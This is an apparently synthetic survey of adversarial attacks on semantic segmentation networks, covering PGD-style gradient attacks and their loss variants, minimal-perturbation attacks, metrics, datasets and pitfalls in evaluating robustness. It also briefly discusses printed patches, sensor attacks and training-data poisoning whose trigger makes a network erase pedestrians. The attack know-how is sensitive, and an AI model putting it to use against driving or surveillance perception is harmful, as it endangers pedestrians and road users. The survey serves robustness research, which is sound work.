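# Adversarial robustness of semantic segmentation networks: digital, physical and sensor attacks, and how they are tested

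## What segmentation networks do and how attacks on them are measured

Semantic segmentation is the computer vision task of assigning a class, such as road, sky or pedestrian, to every pixel of an image. Driving systems, robots and medical imaging software use the resulting map to work out what is where. Neural networks segment ordinary photographs well, but they can fail badly when someone deliberately alters the input, sometimes too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a network keeps its labels correct under such changes. An attacker may alter the image file or the training data, place a printed patch in the street, or aim light at the camera. Much of the subject also applies to LiDAR, a laser scanner that returns a cloud of 3D points, which the network labels instead of pixels.

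*Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (Kerssies, Cavagnero et al., 2025) distinguishes semantic segmentation from instance and panoptic segmentation. A semantic map has one segment per class, so two pedestrians standing side by side merge into one region. Instance segmentation gives every countable object its own segment and skips road and sky, and panoptic segmentation combines the two. Merging objects in a semantic map complicates attack testing, because an attack can remove one pedestrian out of ten and leave the class "pedestrian" in place, with most of its pixels still correct.

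### From an image to a score per class per pixel

An image classifier produces one list of class scores for a whole picture. In *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation*, Long, Shelhamer and Darrell (2014) turned classifiers into segmentation networks by replacing the final layers, which discard position, with convolutions, small filters that compute the same function at every location. Their fully convolutional network (FCN) first produces a coarse grid with one cell for every 32 pixels. Each cell holds 21 scores, one for each class in the PASCAL VOC dataset, including background. Another layer interpolates these scores to full resolution, and links from earlier layers with finer grids restore some of the lost detail.

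The output is therefore an array of height × width × number of classes. A softmax function turns the scores at each pixel into probabilities that add up to one, and the label is the most probable class:

$$\hat{y}_{ij} = \arg\max_{c} f_\theta(x)_{ijc}$$

Here x is the image, θ is the network's weights, and i, j and c index row, column and class. To change a pixel's label, an attacker only has to raise another class's score above the current highest score at that pixel.

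Later designs produce the same kind of output in different ways. *SegFormer* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses a transformer architecture. It cuts the image into 4 × 4 pixel patches, computes features at four resolutions and predicts a score map at a quarter of the original height and width. Kerssies and colleagues use a more recent design with a set of learned vectors called queries. Each query yields one set of class scores and one mask, the region of the image to which those scores apply. Multiplying every query's class probabilities by its mask and summing over the queries gives a score per class per pixel. All these scores are differentiable functions of the input, which gradient attacks depend on.

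### Why a label depends on pixels far away

An output location's receptive field is the part of the image that can influence it. In the three networks that Long and colleagues adapted, it measured 355, 404 and 907 pixels across. Designers have since widened it with gapped ("dilated") filters, pooling over large areas, and self-attention, which lets information from every patch of the image affect how the network processes every other patch. A wider field helps because a grey patch is easier to identify as road or wall when the network can use what surrounds it. However, the nominal size can overstate how much of the image has a real influence. Xie and colleagues mapped which pixels actually affect the output, averaging over 100 street scenes. They found that the field of the convolutional network DeepLabv3+ was fairly small even at its deepest stage, while SegFormer's reached far across the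 image.

Nakka and Salzmann (2019), in *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks*, showed how an attacker can exploit this reach. They took 150 street scenes in which vehicles cover at least 8% of the picture and tried to make each network relabel the moving objects as the nearest background class by altering only static regions such as road and buildings. When they allowed changes only at least 100 pixels from any moving object, in images of 1024 × 512, the attack still converted 60% of the target pixels on PSPNet, 65% on PSANet and 43% on DANet, three networks that pool or attend across the whole picture. It converted 3% on DRN, which relies on dilated filters, and none on a plain FCN. Without the distance limit, the attack converted 64% of the target pixels on the FCN, so that network was also vulnerable in this test, but only to changes closer to the object.

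Context can also make an attack harder. *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness* (2026) describes how networks use neighbouring pixels and global relationships to smooth or correct local predictions, which weakens a perturbation. Pixels near object boundaries or in complex textures flip easily, while attacking pixels whose confidence is 1 has minimal effect. Changing many labels at once is also difficult. In *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017) point out that the receptive fields of different outputs largely overlap, so an attacker cannot choose a separate perturbation for each output pixel. A change that flips one pixel's label may undo the change to its neighbour's. A perturbation can therefore affect distant pixels and still be hard to control.

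### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly to make a network's output wrong. In *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017) start from the definition for classifiers. Given an input x, the attacker seeks the smallest perturbation r, measured by l2 norm, that makes the network assign a chosen label to x + r. For segmentation, the target is a label for each pixel instead of a single label.

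Testers more often turn the problem round, fixing the size of the change and looking for the most damage. Halmosi, Mohos and Jelasity (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation*, write it as

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where δ is the perturbation, y the true label map, and L the loss, a measure of error that is commonly an average over all pixels. The smallest-change version tells a tester how little suffices, for example to make 99% of the pixels wrong. The fixed-budget version gives a score at a stated ε, which is easier to compare across networks. Neither means much until the tester has settled four things: where the attacker gets in, what the attacker knows, how large the change may be, and what it should achieve.

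### Where the attacker gets in

A digital attack alters the stored image after the camera has produced it. A physical attack takes effect earlier, in the scene or at the sensor. A patch attack confines the change to one visible region and can be digital (pasted into the file) or physical (printed and placed in the street). A sensor attack disturbs the camera or its signal path with light, sound or electromagnetic waves. An attacker can also tamper with the training data. In *Poisoning the Pixels* (2026), the attacker alters some of the training images so that a trigger shown later makes the network erase or relabel pedestrians or vehicles. The trigger can be a printed sticker, so one attack may combine altered training data with a physical object.

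Understanding the physical attack routes requires knowing the order of the sensing pipeline, which Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) describe for vehicles in *SoK*. Light from the scene passes through one or more lenses and then a colour filter array, a mosaic that lets most sensor elements record just one colour. The sensor chip turns the light into electrical values, and a readout circuit digitises them. Many CMOS chips use a rolling shutter, which reads the picture line by line, so the top and bottom record slightly different moments. After some processing on the chip, the data travels over a serial link to the image signal processor (ISP). The ISP rebuilds full colour from the mosaic and usually reduces the number of bits per pixel. It may also correct colour and noise, or scale, crop or compress the picture. The segmentation network then receives the processed picture as input. Software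 at the end of the pipeline can also send commands to earlier stages, for instance to change the exposure.

A digital attack bypasses the camera and sets each pixel value exactly. A printed pattern reaches the network only after the lens, mosaic, readout and ISP have each altered it. Metzen and colleagues note that their own method does not directly give a physical-world attack, because it needs precise control of the digital representation of the scene.

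### What the attacker knows

*Proxy-Embedding as an Adversarial Teacher* (2025) uses the standard division between white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full access to the network's architecture and parameters, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker lacks that access. White-box attacks approximate the worst case, which is why testers use them even though few real attackers have the weights of a car's perception system. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a large benchmark study, gives this reason for using them. A black-box attacker can still know something about the task. The poisoner in *Poisoning the Pixels*, for example, has no access to the architecture, parameters or training procedure, but knows the task well enough to collect a similar dataset and prepare the attack on it.

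Some attacks also require knowledge of the true labels. The formula of Halmosi and colleagues uses the true label map y, which a tester has but an attacker in the street does not. Metzen and colleagues and Nakka and Salzmann instead build their attacks from the network's own prediction on the clean image. If the network is accurate, this prediction mostly matches the true map, but it differs on objects the network mislabels.

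### How large a change is allowed

The perturbation budget, ε, is the maximum size of the change under some norm. The l-infinity norm limits the change to each pixel value separately. Colour images commonly store values from 0 to 255, and the usual budget of 8/255 allows each value to change by up to 8 steps, about 3% of the range. Arnab and colleagues tested budgets from 0.25 to 32 on that scale. Even 0.25 caused errors in all their networks, and they stopped at 32 because the change had become conspicuous. They judged that changes become visible at about 4, whereas Metzen and colleagues describe noise of size 10 as perceptible only on closer inspection.

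An l2 limit caps the total change to an image but lets the attacker change some values more than others. For the same change per value, the l2 norm grows with image size, which makes l2 limits easy to misread. Changing every value of a 1024 × 512 colour image by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 39, while the same change to a 512 × 512 image gives about 28.

Neither norm suits a visible attack. A poster can be any printable colour, so the sensible limit is its area. For poisoned data, the sensible limit is the share of training images that the attacker alters.

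### What the attacker wants

In an untargeted attack, the attacker wants to cause general damage, and any wrong label counts as a success. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the false segmentation map that the network should output. Metzen and colleagues define two kinds of targeted attack. In the first, the attacker picks a fixed map, such as one of an empty scene recorded earlier, and makes the network output it whatever the camera films. A burglar could use this to hide from a static surveillance camera. In the second, the attacker removes one class, such as pedestrians, and leaves the rest of the map unchanged. To build that target, Metzen and colleagues copy the network's prediction for the unmodified image and give each pedestrian pixel the label of the nearest non-pedestrian pixel.

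To evaluate an attack that erases a class, testers need to measure both how much of the class disappears and how much of the remaining segmentation is preserved. Metzen and colleagues tested a single noise pattern, at ε = 10, on validation images it had not been fitted to. When their loss weighted all pixels equally, the pattern hid 41% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 96% of the background labels. Pedestrians take up so little of a street scene that the background dominated the optimisation. After they shifted nearly all the weight to the pedestrians, the attack hid 92% of the pedestrian pixels and preserved 86% of the background labels. Test scores averaged over pixels also give small objects little weight.

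### Accuracy, IoU and mIoU

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels with the correct label. It rewards a network for getting the common classes right. The organisers of the PASCAL VOC challenge therefore used mean class accuracy in 2007, averaging the share of correct pixels over the classes. As Wang, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Evaluation Metrics for Semantic Segmentation*, recount, that measure ignored false positives, so a network could gain by painting a class too generously. In 2008 the organisers switched to intersection over union, IoU, which remains the standard:

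$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP + FN}$$

For a given class, TP (true positives) counts the pixels that have the class in both prediction and truth, FP (false positives) those with it only in the prediction, and FN (false negatives) those with it only in the truth. mIoU is the mean IoU over classes.

If an image has 950 pixels of road and 50 of a pedestrian, and an attack makes the network label them all as road, pixel accuracy is still 95%. Road IoU is 950 / (950 + 50) = 0.95, because the 50 pedestrian pixels count as false positives for road. Pedestrian IoU is 0, so mIoU, the mean of the two, is 0.475. Missing the pedestrian therefore lowers mIoU much more than it lowers pixel accuracy.

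That holds for one image. A test set has hundreds, and researchers usually pool them by adding up TP, FP and FN over the whole dataset, then computing one IoU per class. Suppose a second image shows a pedestrian close to the camera, with 500 pixels of pedestrian and 500 of road, and the network labels every pixel correctly.

| | Image 1 (pedestrian erased) | Image 2 (all correct) | Pooled | Mean of the two images |
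|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel accuracy | 95% | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Road IoU | 0.950 | 1.000 | 0.967 | 0.975 |
| Pedestrian IoU | 0 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.500 |
| mIoU | 0.475 | 1.000 | 0.938 | 0.738 |

The network missed the farther of the two pedestrians, but the pooled pedestrian IoU is still 0.909 because the nearer one has ten times as many pixels. Image-wise mIoU, which averages the mIoU of each image, is 0.738. Real size differences are larger. In one street dataset, Wang and colleagues show a car whose front wheel alone fills about 600,000 pixels and another car that covers about 1,000.

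The image-wise score needs a rule for classes that an image doesn't contain. Wang and colleagues leave them out of that image's average, even if the network predicted them. So if an attack makes the network label 50 pixels of a 1,000-pixel empty road as pedestrian, the image scores 0.95, its road IoU, whereas pooling counts those 50 pixels as false positives for the pedestrian class. Images without pedestrians also reduce the weight of pedestrian errors in the image-wise score. Adding one perfectly labelled empty road to the two images above raises the score from 0.738 to 0.825. Wang and colleagues offer a variant that averages each class over the images containing it, then averages over classes. With the same added image, this variant rises only slightly, to 0.742. A published image-wise figure is hard to interpret without knowing which of the two averages the tester used.

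Wang and colleagues trained 15 networks on 12 datasets and found that, on clean images, the networks' ranks differed only slightly between pooled and image-level scores. Under attack, the choice of score can matter a good deal. Halmosi and colleagues found that small objects vanished from the output of supposedly robust networks whose pooled scores looked respectable. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* reports that mIoU, mean class accuracy and pixel accuracy correlate strongly across networks. This is probably to be expected, because its untargeted attacks damage the whole map, whereas an attack on one small class makes the measures diverge.

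Some papers also report scores relative to the network's results on clean images, so the scores don't show absolute accuracy. Nakka and Salzmann compute mIoU between the attacked prediction and the clean prediction, so an attack that changes nothing gives a score of 1.0, even if the network segments clean images poorly. Arnab and colleagues divide IoU under attack by IoU on clean images. A ratio of 0.5 therefore means an IoU under attack of 40% if the clean IoU is 80%, but 30% if it is 60%.

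### The datasets

Most experiments use a handful of public datasets. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (Cordts, Enzweiler and colleagues, 2016) presents Cityscapes, which consists of street video from 50 cities. It has 5,000 finely annotated images, including 2,975 for training and 500 for validation, and testers normally score 19 classes. The images measure 2048 × 1024 pixels, but many robustness studies halve both dimensions to save memory, which leaves a distant pedestrian with a quarter of its pixels.

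PASCAL VOC contains internet photographs with 20 object classes plus background. Halmosi and colleagues found that background makes up 74% of the validation pixels, so a network that labelled everything as background would score 74% pixel accuracy but an mIoU of only about 3.5%. ADE20K covers indoor and outdoor scenes in 150 categories. It has about 20,000 training and 2,000 validation images, according to *Exploring vision transformer layer choosing for semantic segmentation* (2023). BDD100K comes from 100,000 dashcam videos of American roads, filmed by day and night in varied weather, and about 10,000 of its frames are labelled pixel by pixel.

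Scores cannot be compared across these datasets. Wang and colleagues trained DeepLabV3+ separately on three of them and measured a clean pooled mIoU of 80.9% on Cityscapes, 81.1% on PASCAL VOC and 46.3% on ADE20K. For this design, an mIoU of 40% under attack would therefore mean a loss of about 41 points on Cityscapes but about 6 on ADE20K. The best ADE20K results have since risen, to 63.6% in *The Missing Point in Vision Transformers for Universal Image Segmentation* (2025).

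## White-box digital attacks

In a white-box digital attack, the attacker has the network's weights and edits the stored image directly. Most such attacks on segmentation networks build on projected gradient descent (PGD), which came from image classification. It changes the image in small steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\big(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

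Here x^t is the image after t steps, α is the step size, and Π_ε clips each pixel value to within ε of the original. Each entry of the gradient ∇L shows whether raising the corresponding pixel value would raise or lower the loss. PGD uses only the sign of each entry, so every value moves by the full α in the direction that increases the loss. *SegPGD* (Gu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) uses the usual budget of 8/255, a random starting point within it, and a step of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.5/255. A value that starts at the original and keeps moving in one direction reaches the limit in four steps.

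### Why plain PGD stalls

The usual loss is cross-entropy averaged over all pixels. For one pixel it is −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the true class. Its gradient with respect to the true class's score has size 1 − p. A pixel that the network already labels wrongly, with p = 0.01, therefore contributes a gradient of size 0.99, while one that it still labels correctly, with p = 0.9, contributes 0.1.

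The network's outputs for a misclassified pixel and a correctly classified one depend on many of the same input values. When raising the loss at the two pixels requires opposite changes to an input value, the attack usually makes the change that raises it at the misclassified pixel. Lowering that pixel's probability for the correct class from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the loss but changes no label, so mIoU stays the same. Attacks on classifiers don't have this problem, because a classifier gives one label per image and the attack is finished once that label is wrong.

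*CosPGD* (Agnihotri, Jung and Keuper, 2023) tested PGD on DeepLabV3, a convolutional network, using PASCAL VOC images and a budget of 8/255. PGD cut mIoU from 76.2% to 7.0% in 10 steps, but mIoU was still 7.0% after 100 steps. The paper's example images show one way mIoU can stop falling, which is that PGD makes the network assign nearly the whole image to a class that is present, so the region where that class belongs stays correct.

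### Giving correct pixels more weight

SegPGD, the attack of Gu and colleagues, splits the loss into two sums, one over the pixels that are still correct (P^T) and one over those that are already wrong (P^F):

$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{HW}\sum_{j \in P^T} L_j + \frac{\lambda}{HW}\sum_{k \in P^F} L_k, \qquad \lambda(t) = \frac{t-1}{2T}$$

H and W are the image's height and width, L_j and L_k are the cross-entropy losses of single pixels, and T is the total number of steps. The weight λ starts at 0, so the first step uses only correct pixels. It then rises towards 1/2, at which point both groups count equally, as in PGD. In a run of ten steps, the two example pixels contribute these gradients if their probabilities stay fixed:

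| | λ | Wrong pixel (p = 0.01) | Correct pixel (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, every step | – | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| SegPGD, step 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.095 |
| SegPGD, step 3 | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| SegPGD, step 6 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.075 |
| SegPGD, step 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.055 |

The correct pixel has the larger gradient only in the first two steps, or roughly the first fifth of a longer run. In a real attack, p changes with the image, so the gradients are less unequal. For example, a correct pixel whose p has fallen to 0.5 has an unweighted gradient of 0.5.

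Gu and colleagues argue against leaving λ at 0, which makes the attack ignore misclassified pixels, because those pixels can become correct again after a few steps. In their tests, the rising schedule did better than λ = 0 and better than fixed values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Two curved schedules worked about as well as the linear one.

The main comparison of SegPGD with PGD covers PSPNet and DeepLabV3, each trained on PASCAL VOC and on Cityscapes, with and without adversarial training. For the same number of steps, SegPGD lowered mIoU more than PGD. The undefended PSPNet for PASCAL VOC has a clean mIoU of 76.6%, which fell to 36.8% after one step of PGD and 30.8% after one step of SegPGD. When the same network was adversarially trained with a three-step attack, its mIoU was 13.9% after 100 steps of PGD and 9.7% after 100 steps of SegPGD. With a seven-step training attack, the difference was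 smaller, with 17.0% after PGD and 16.2% after SegPGD.

### Weighting pixels by confidence

SegPGD gives a correct pixel the same weight whether the network is barely right or almost certain, and the weight jumps when the label flips. CosPGD replaces this two-way split with a continuous weight:

$$L = \sum_{i} \cos\big(\mathrm{softmax}(f_\theta(x)_i),\, y_i\big) \cdot L_i$$

Here y_i is the true label as a vector, with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The cosine between y_i and the predicted probabilities is near 1 when the network is confident and right, and near 0 when it is confident and wrong. With only two classes and the weight treated as constant within each step, the wrong example pixel contributes 0.01 and the correct one 0.099. The attack needs no schedule because a pixel's weight falls as its prediction moves away from the truth.

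Agnihotri and colleagues compared the three attacks on the undefended DeepLabV3. The table gives mIoU in per cent after different numbers of steps.

| Steps | PGD | SegPGD | CosPGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10.69 | 6.76 | 4.44 |
| 10 | 7.02 | 3.84 | 0.69 |
| 40 | 6.79 | 2.69 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 7.01 | 2.15 | 0.005 |

A step takes about the same time in SegPGD and CosPGD, so they can fairly be compared step for step. In Agnihotri and colleagues' results, CosPGD leaves 4.44% on DeepLabV3 and 7.03% on PSPNet after three steps. This contradicts their claim that three steps are enough for CosPGD to correctly rank DeepLabV3 as more robust. The order has reversed by step 10, when both networks are below 1%. A ranking from a three-step attack is unreliable with either loss.

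CosPGD's lead is much smaller on a defended network, and it depends on the budget and the number of steps. Agnihotri and colleagues attacked an adversarially trained UPerNet, another convolutional network. At a budget of 8/255, CosPGD left 43.7% after 10 steps and SegPGD left 44.5%. After 300 steps, SegPGD was stronger, leaving 38.7% against CosPGD's 39.5%. At 16/255, CosPGD was slightly stronger after 300 steps, leaving 2.9% against 3.4%.

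Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, change the loss itself. Tsallis cross-entropy has an adjustable parameter q:

$$L_q(p) = \frac{1 - p^{1-q}}{1-q}$$

As q approaches 1, this becomes ordinary cross-entropy. For q below 1, the loss cannot exceed 1/(1 − q), so a few hopelessly wrong pixels can no longer dominate the average. The gradient with respect to the true class's score becomes p^(1−q) × (1 − p), which is largest at

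$$p^{*} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The attacker can therefore use q to choose which pixels matter most. The gradient is largest at p = 0.75 when q = −2, at p = 0.5 when q = 0, and at p = 0 when q = 1, as in plain PGD. TsallisPGD increases q linearly from −2 to 1 during the attack. At the start, the misclassified example pixel contributes about a millionth and the correctly classified one 0.073. If their probabilities are again held fixed, the correctly classified pixel has the larger gradient until q reaches about 0.49, 83% of the way through the run.

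Matyasko and colleagues found no single q that was best across all the datasets, networks and budgets they tried. They compared six schedules on validation images and used the one that was best on average, unchanged, in the final tests. Every attack in those tests ran for 300 steps and set its step size automatically in the same way, so only the losses differed. The table shows mIoU in per cent for an adversarially trained UPerNet on PASCAL VOC, where clean mIoU is 75.2%. The Jensen–Shannon loss measures the distance between prediction and label, and keeps gradients small on misclassified pixels. Masked cross-entropy leaves out misclassified pixels.

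| Loss | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (plain PGD) | 65.5 | 45.8 | 23.2 |
| SegPGD | 64.7 | 39.1 | 11.6 |
| CosPGD | 65.0 | 40.1 | 12.6 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 64.8 | 41.5 | 15.2 |
| Masked cross-entropy | 65.8 | 40.4 | 10.1 |
| TsallisPGD | 64.7 | 39.0 | 9.7 |

The choice of loss hardly matters at a budget of 4/255, but at 12/255 the network appears more than twice as robust under plain PGD as under TsallisPGD. TsallisPGD had or tied for the lowest mIoU in 13 of the 21 combinations of network, dataset and budget. Its average rank was 1.57, and CosPGD came next with 2.57. However, its margin over the best rival was often only a few tenths of a point, so most of the benefit comes from replacing plain cross-entropy.

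The results for masked cross-entropy only partly support the warning from Gu and colleagues about ignoring wrong pixels. Masking was the weakest of the six losses on the defended networks at 4/255, where most pixels stay correct, but it was among the strongest at larger budgets and on undefended networks. Pixels that become correct again may matter less when the attack has 300 steps to flip them back.

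EroSeg, the attack from *Erosion Attack for Adversarial Training to Enhance Semantic Segmentation Robustness*, also leaves wrong pixels out, but it brings in the correct ones in order of confidence. It starts with those the network is least sure of and then spreads to the rest, because changing the uncertain pixels first should weaken the context that supports their neighbours' labels. The loss at step t is proportional to

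$$L_t = \sum_{i} m_i^t \, w_i \, L_i, \qquad \tau_t = 1 - (1-\tau_0)\,e^{-\beta t}$$

The mask m is 1 for correctly classified pixels whose confidence is below the threshold τ_t, and 0 for all others. The weight w is 0.7 for objects and 0.3 for background, because attacking object pixels did more damage in a preliminary test. With the published settings, τ₀ = 0.8 and β = 0.8, the threshold rises to 0.91 at step 1, 0.96 at step 2 and 0.98 at step 3. The correct example pixel, with p = 0.9, is above the starting threshold, but the mask includes it at step 1. By step 10 the threshold exceeds 0.9999, so the mask includes practically every correct pixel.

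The spreading phase is therefore short. The tests vary τ₀ and β but include no run in which all correct pixels count from the start, so it's unclear how much the gradual spread contributes. In practice, TsallisPGD starts with similar pixels, although it looks like the opposite approach because Matyasko and colleagues describe its early steps as aimed at confident, correct pixels. At q = −2, a correct pixel with p = 0.75 has a gradient of 0.105, while one with p = 0.99 has a gradient of 0.0097.

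On PASCAL VOC, EroSeg brought mIoU below 3% by step 10 and did better than PGD, SegPGD, CosPGD and one other attack in the same tests. But Agnihotri and colleagues report mIoU of 0.69% and 0.41% for CosPGD after 10 steps on the same two network designs with the same budget. The two papers used different trained networks and code, so EroSeg's lead over CosPGD needs an independent comparison, which the tests by Matyasko and colleagues don't provide.

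### Seeking the smallest change that is enough

All these attacks fix the budget and look for the most damage. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022), in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation*, instead fix the damage and look for the smallest change:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \arg\max_{c} f_\theta(x+\delta)_{ic} \neq y_i \ \text{ for every pixel } i$$

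Each pixel adds one constraint, so a full-size Cityscapes image has more than two million. Rony and colleagues count the attack as successful when it satisfies 99% of them.

The ALMA prox attack gives every pixel its own penalty. The penalty's weight grows while the pixel is classified correctly and can shrink once its label has changed, so the attack shifts towards the pixels that are still correct. Some pixels may never be misclassified, and their penalties would keep growing and enlarge the perturbation. The attack therefore gradually drops the pixels that are hardest to misclassify, up to 1% of the total.

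Reducing the l-infinity norm is awkward for gradient methods, because the norm depends only on the largest entry of δ. ALMA prox handles this in two stages at each step. It first follows the gradient of the penalties. Then it clips all entries of δ to a common limit β, chosen to minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|\delta_\beta - \delta\|_2^2 + s\beta$$

where δ_β is the clipped perturbation and s is the step size. The first term keeps the result close to what the gradient step produced, and the second favours a lower limit. A simple search over β finds the best value.

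In tests by Rony and colleagues on Cityscapes, misclassifying 99% of pixels took a median change of 0.24/255 on DeepLabV3+ and 0.33/255 on a SegFormer. PGD with cross-entropy did far worse, stalling short of 99% on at least half the images even with budgets up to the full range of pixel values.

These tiny perturbations measure the network's robustness, but not all of them survive being saved in an image file. Standard image files store pixel values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. If the original values are whole numbers and every change is less than 0.5, rounding restores the original image exactly. Rony and colleagues acknowledge that neither their attack nor the others they tested produce images with values rounded to whole numbers.

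A tester needs to find the smallest change that makes an attack succeed when a fixed budget reduces every network to the same score. At 8/255, CosPGD brought a small SegFormer on ADE20K to an mIoU of 0.00% in 10 steps. Two networks that both score zero can't be ranked by that score, but one may still need a larger change than the other. Finding the smallest change for each image also lets a tester plot how many images withstand any given budget.

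A fixed budget is the better choice when the tester already knows how much an attacker may change, or wants to know which classes the attack affects. The 99% criterion doesn't measure the effect on each class. An attack that erases every pedestrian but leaves the road intact counts as a failure, as does one that flips 98% of the pixels. ALMA prox is also slow, taking about 24 hours to run its 500 steps on the 500 Cityscapes validation images with the largest network tested.

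### The first attacks and the belief in robust architectures

Researchers first adapted gradient attacks to segmentation in 2017. Cihang Xie and colleagues introduced Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), which works on both segmentation and object detection. As Rony and colleagues describe it, DAG sums the loss over the pixels whose labels it has not yet changed, scales the gradient to a fixed maximum and adds it to the perturbation. It repeats this until enough pixels are misclassified. The original method required every pixel to be misclassified, but the released code stops at 99%. DAG was quick, averaging 63 passes through the network, but it does not limit the size of the total perturbation. On the two Cityscapes networks above, its median perturbation was about 6/255 and 9/255, roughly 25 times that of ALMA prox.

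The same year, Fischer and colleagues tried a targeted attack that erases one class, the kind Metzen and colleagues later used for hiding pedestrians.

Arnab and colleagues then compared how well eight architectures resist attack, testing some with more than one backbone, the part that extracts features from the image. Networks with a ResNet backbone kept more of their accuracy than those with the older VGG. DeepLab v2, which processes the image at several scales, was more robust than PSPNet, although PSPNet was more accurate on clean images. Size didn't explain the differences. E-Net, with 1.5 MB of parameters, was affected about as much as Dilated-Net, with 513 MB, until the perturbations became visible. Arnab and colleagues concluded that inherently more robust networks should be preferred for safety-critical systems.

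Their attacks were weak by later standards. They used either one step or min(ε + 4, ⌈1.25ε⌉) steps, where ε is the perturbation budget in units of 1/255. The formula gives one step at a budget of 0.5/255 and two at 1/255. At large budgets on Cityscapes, the single-step attacks seemed to do more damage than the iterative ones, which suggests that the iterative attacks were far from the worst case.

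Later attacks showed that segmentation networks are easier to fool than they had seemed. Rony and colleagues report that their attack cut mIoU to 2.1% at 0.55/255, compared with about 50% at 1/255 in the earlier study. They tested a newer network on larger images, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. A test by Matyasko and colleagues suggests that the number of steps matters a great deal. On an undefended PSPNet with a clean mIoU of 68.6% on Cityscapes, 300 steps of plain PGD left 12.9% at a budget of only 0.25/255, and masked cross-entropy left 5.0%.

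The ranking of architectures is less settled. The later attack papers mostly test other networks, so they don't show whether ResNet or multiscale designs would still be more robust. Arnab and colleagues found that the gap between the best and worst networks narrowed under their stronger, iterative attack. If every undefended network scores close to zero, an advantage of a few points offers little protection.

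### What the tester has to choose

The choice of loss matters most when the perturbation budget is large enough to flip many pixels. Plain cross-entropy is a useful baseline, but a small drop in mIoU under it is poor evidence of robustness. TsallisPGD performed best on average among the losses tested under equal conditions. No loss is strongest in every case, so running several and keeping the worst result for each image, as attack ensembles do, gives a harder test. When Matyasko and colleagues combined several fixed values of q this way on the defended UPerNet at 12/255, pixel accuracy fell to 27.2%, versus 31.5% with the best single value.

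The step size should be smaller than the budget, because clipping discards the part of a step that exceeds the budget. Agnihotri and colleagues tried steps from 0.005 to 0.1 with a budget of 0.03, and found CosPGD less sensitive to step size than PGD or SegPGD as long as the step stayed within the budget. A tester can also use AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts the step size when progress stalls. Matyasko and colleagues used it for every attack in their comparison.

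The number of steps an attack needs depends on the network and the perturbation budget. With CosPGD on the defended UPerNet, going from 10 steps to 300 lowered mIoU from 64.2% to 64.1% at 4/255, but from 11.2% to 2.9% at 16/255. Plotting mIoU against the number of steps shows whether it is still falling. A flat curve does not prove that the attack has found the worst case, since PGD levelled off at 7% on a network where CosPGD reached almost zero.

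The l-infinity norm is the usual choice and makes results easier to compare with published ones. An l2 budget needs more care with large images. Agnihotri and colleagues tested an l2 budget of 128/255, a common value in work on classifiers. Spread evenly over a 512 × 512 colour image, it would change each value by only about 0.14/255. Even so, 100 steps lowered the mIoU of DeepLabV3 from 76.2% to 19.8% with PGD, 14.8% with SegPGD and 11.0% with CosPGD. The older Carlini–Wagner attack, which seeks a small l2 change by penalising its size in the loss, lowered mIoU only to 71.8%, so testing with that attack alone would have made the network seem almost immune.

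An untargeted attack measures how far the network can fail, but the resulting map is often so implausible that a simple check could reject it. A targeted attack can produce a believable map, such as a street without cars. Rony and colleagues used an all-background target for PASCAL VOC and a typical street layout for Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, the median perturbation for DeepLabV3+ rose from 0.24/255 without a target to 1.15/255 with one. On PASCAL VOC it fell from 0.32/255 to 0.25/255, because most pixels there are already background. A targeted attack's difficulty depends on how much of the map it has to change, so its score is hard to interpret unless the tester also publishes the target.

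## Checking that a robustness score is real

An attack may miss the most damaging image its budget allows, so the mIoU measured under attack is an upper bound on the network's score against the best possible attacker. If the attack is weak, the measured mIoU can be far above that score, and the network can look robust when it isn't.

This has happened repeatedly with adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images so that it learns to label them correctly. *On Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models* (Halmosi and Jelasity, 2023) tested several versions of PSPNet on Cityscapes with a budget of 0.03, or about 8/255. One was trained with DDC-AT, a method that Xu, Zhao and Jia published in 2021. The table shows mIoU in per cent. The CIRA+ attack raises the cross-entropy loss and pushes the network's internal features towards a random direction.

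| Training | Clean | PGD, 6 steps | PGD, 120 steps | CIRA+, 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.6 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| DDC-AT | 71.7 | 28.7 | 14.3 | 0.5 |
| PGD, half of each batch attacked | 69.0 | 25.8 | 14.7 | 0.7 |
| PGD, whole batch attacked | 42.5 | 19.0 | 11.3 | 13.8 |

The DDC-AT row contains two warning signs. The score halves when PGD runs for more steps, and it drops almost to zero when the attack uses a different loss. A tester who stopped at 120 steps of PGD would have wrongly ranked DDC-AT above the network trained only on attacked images.

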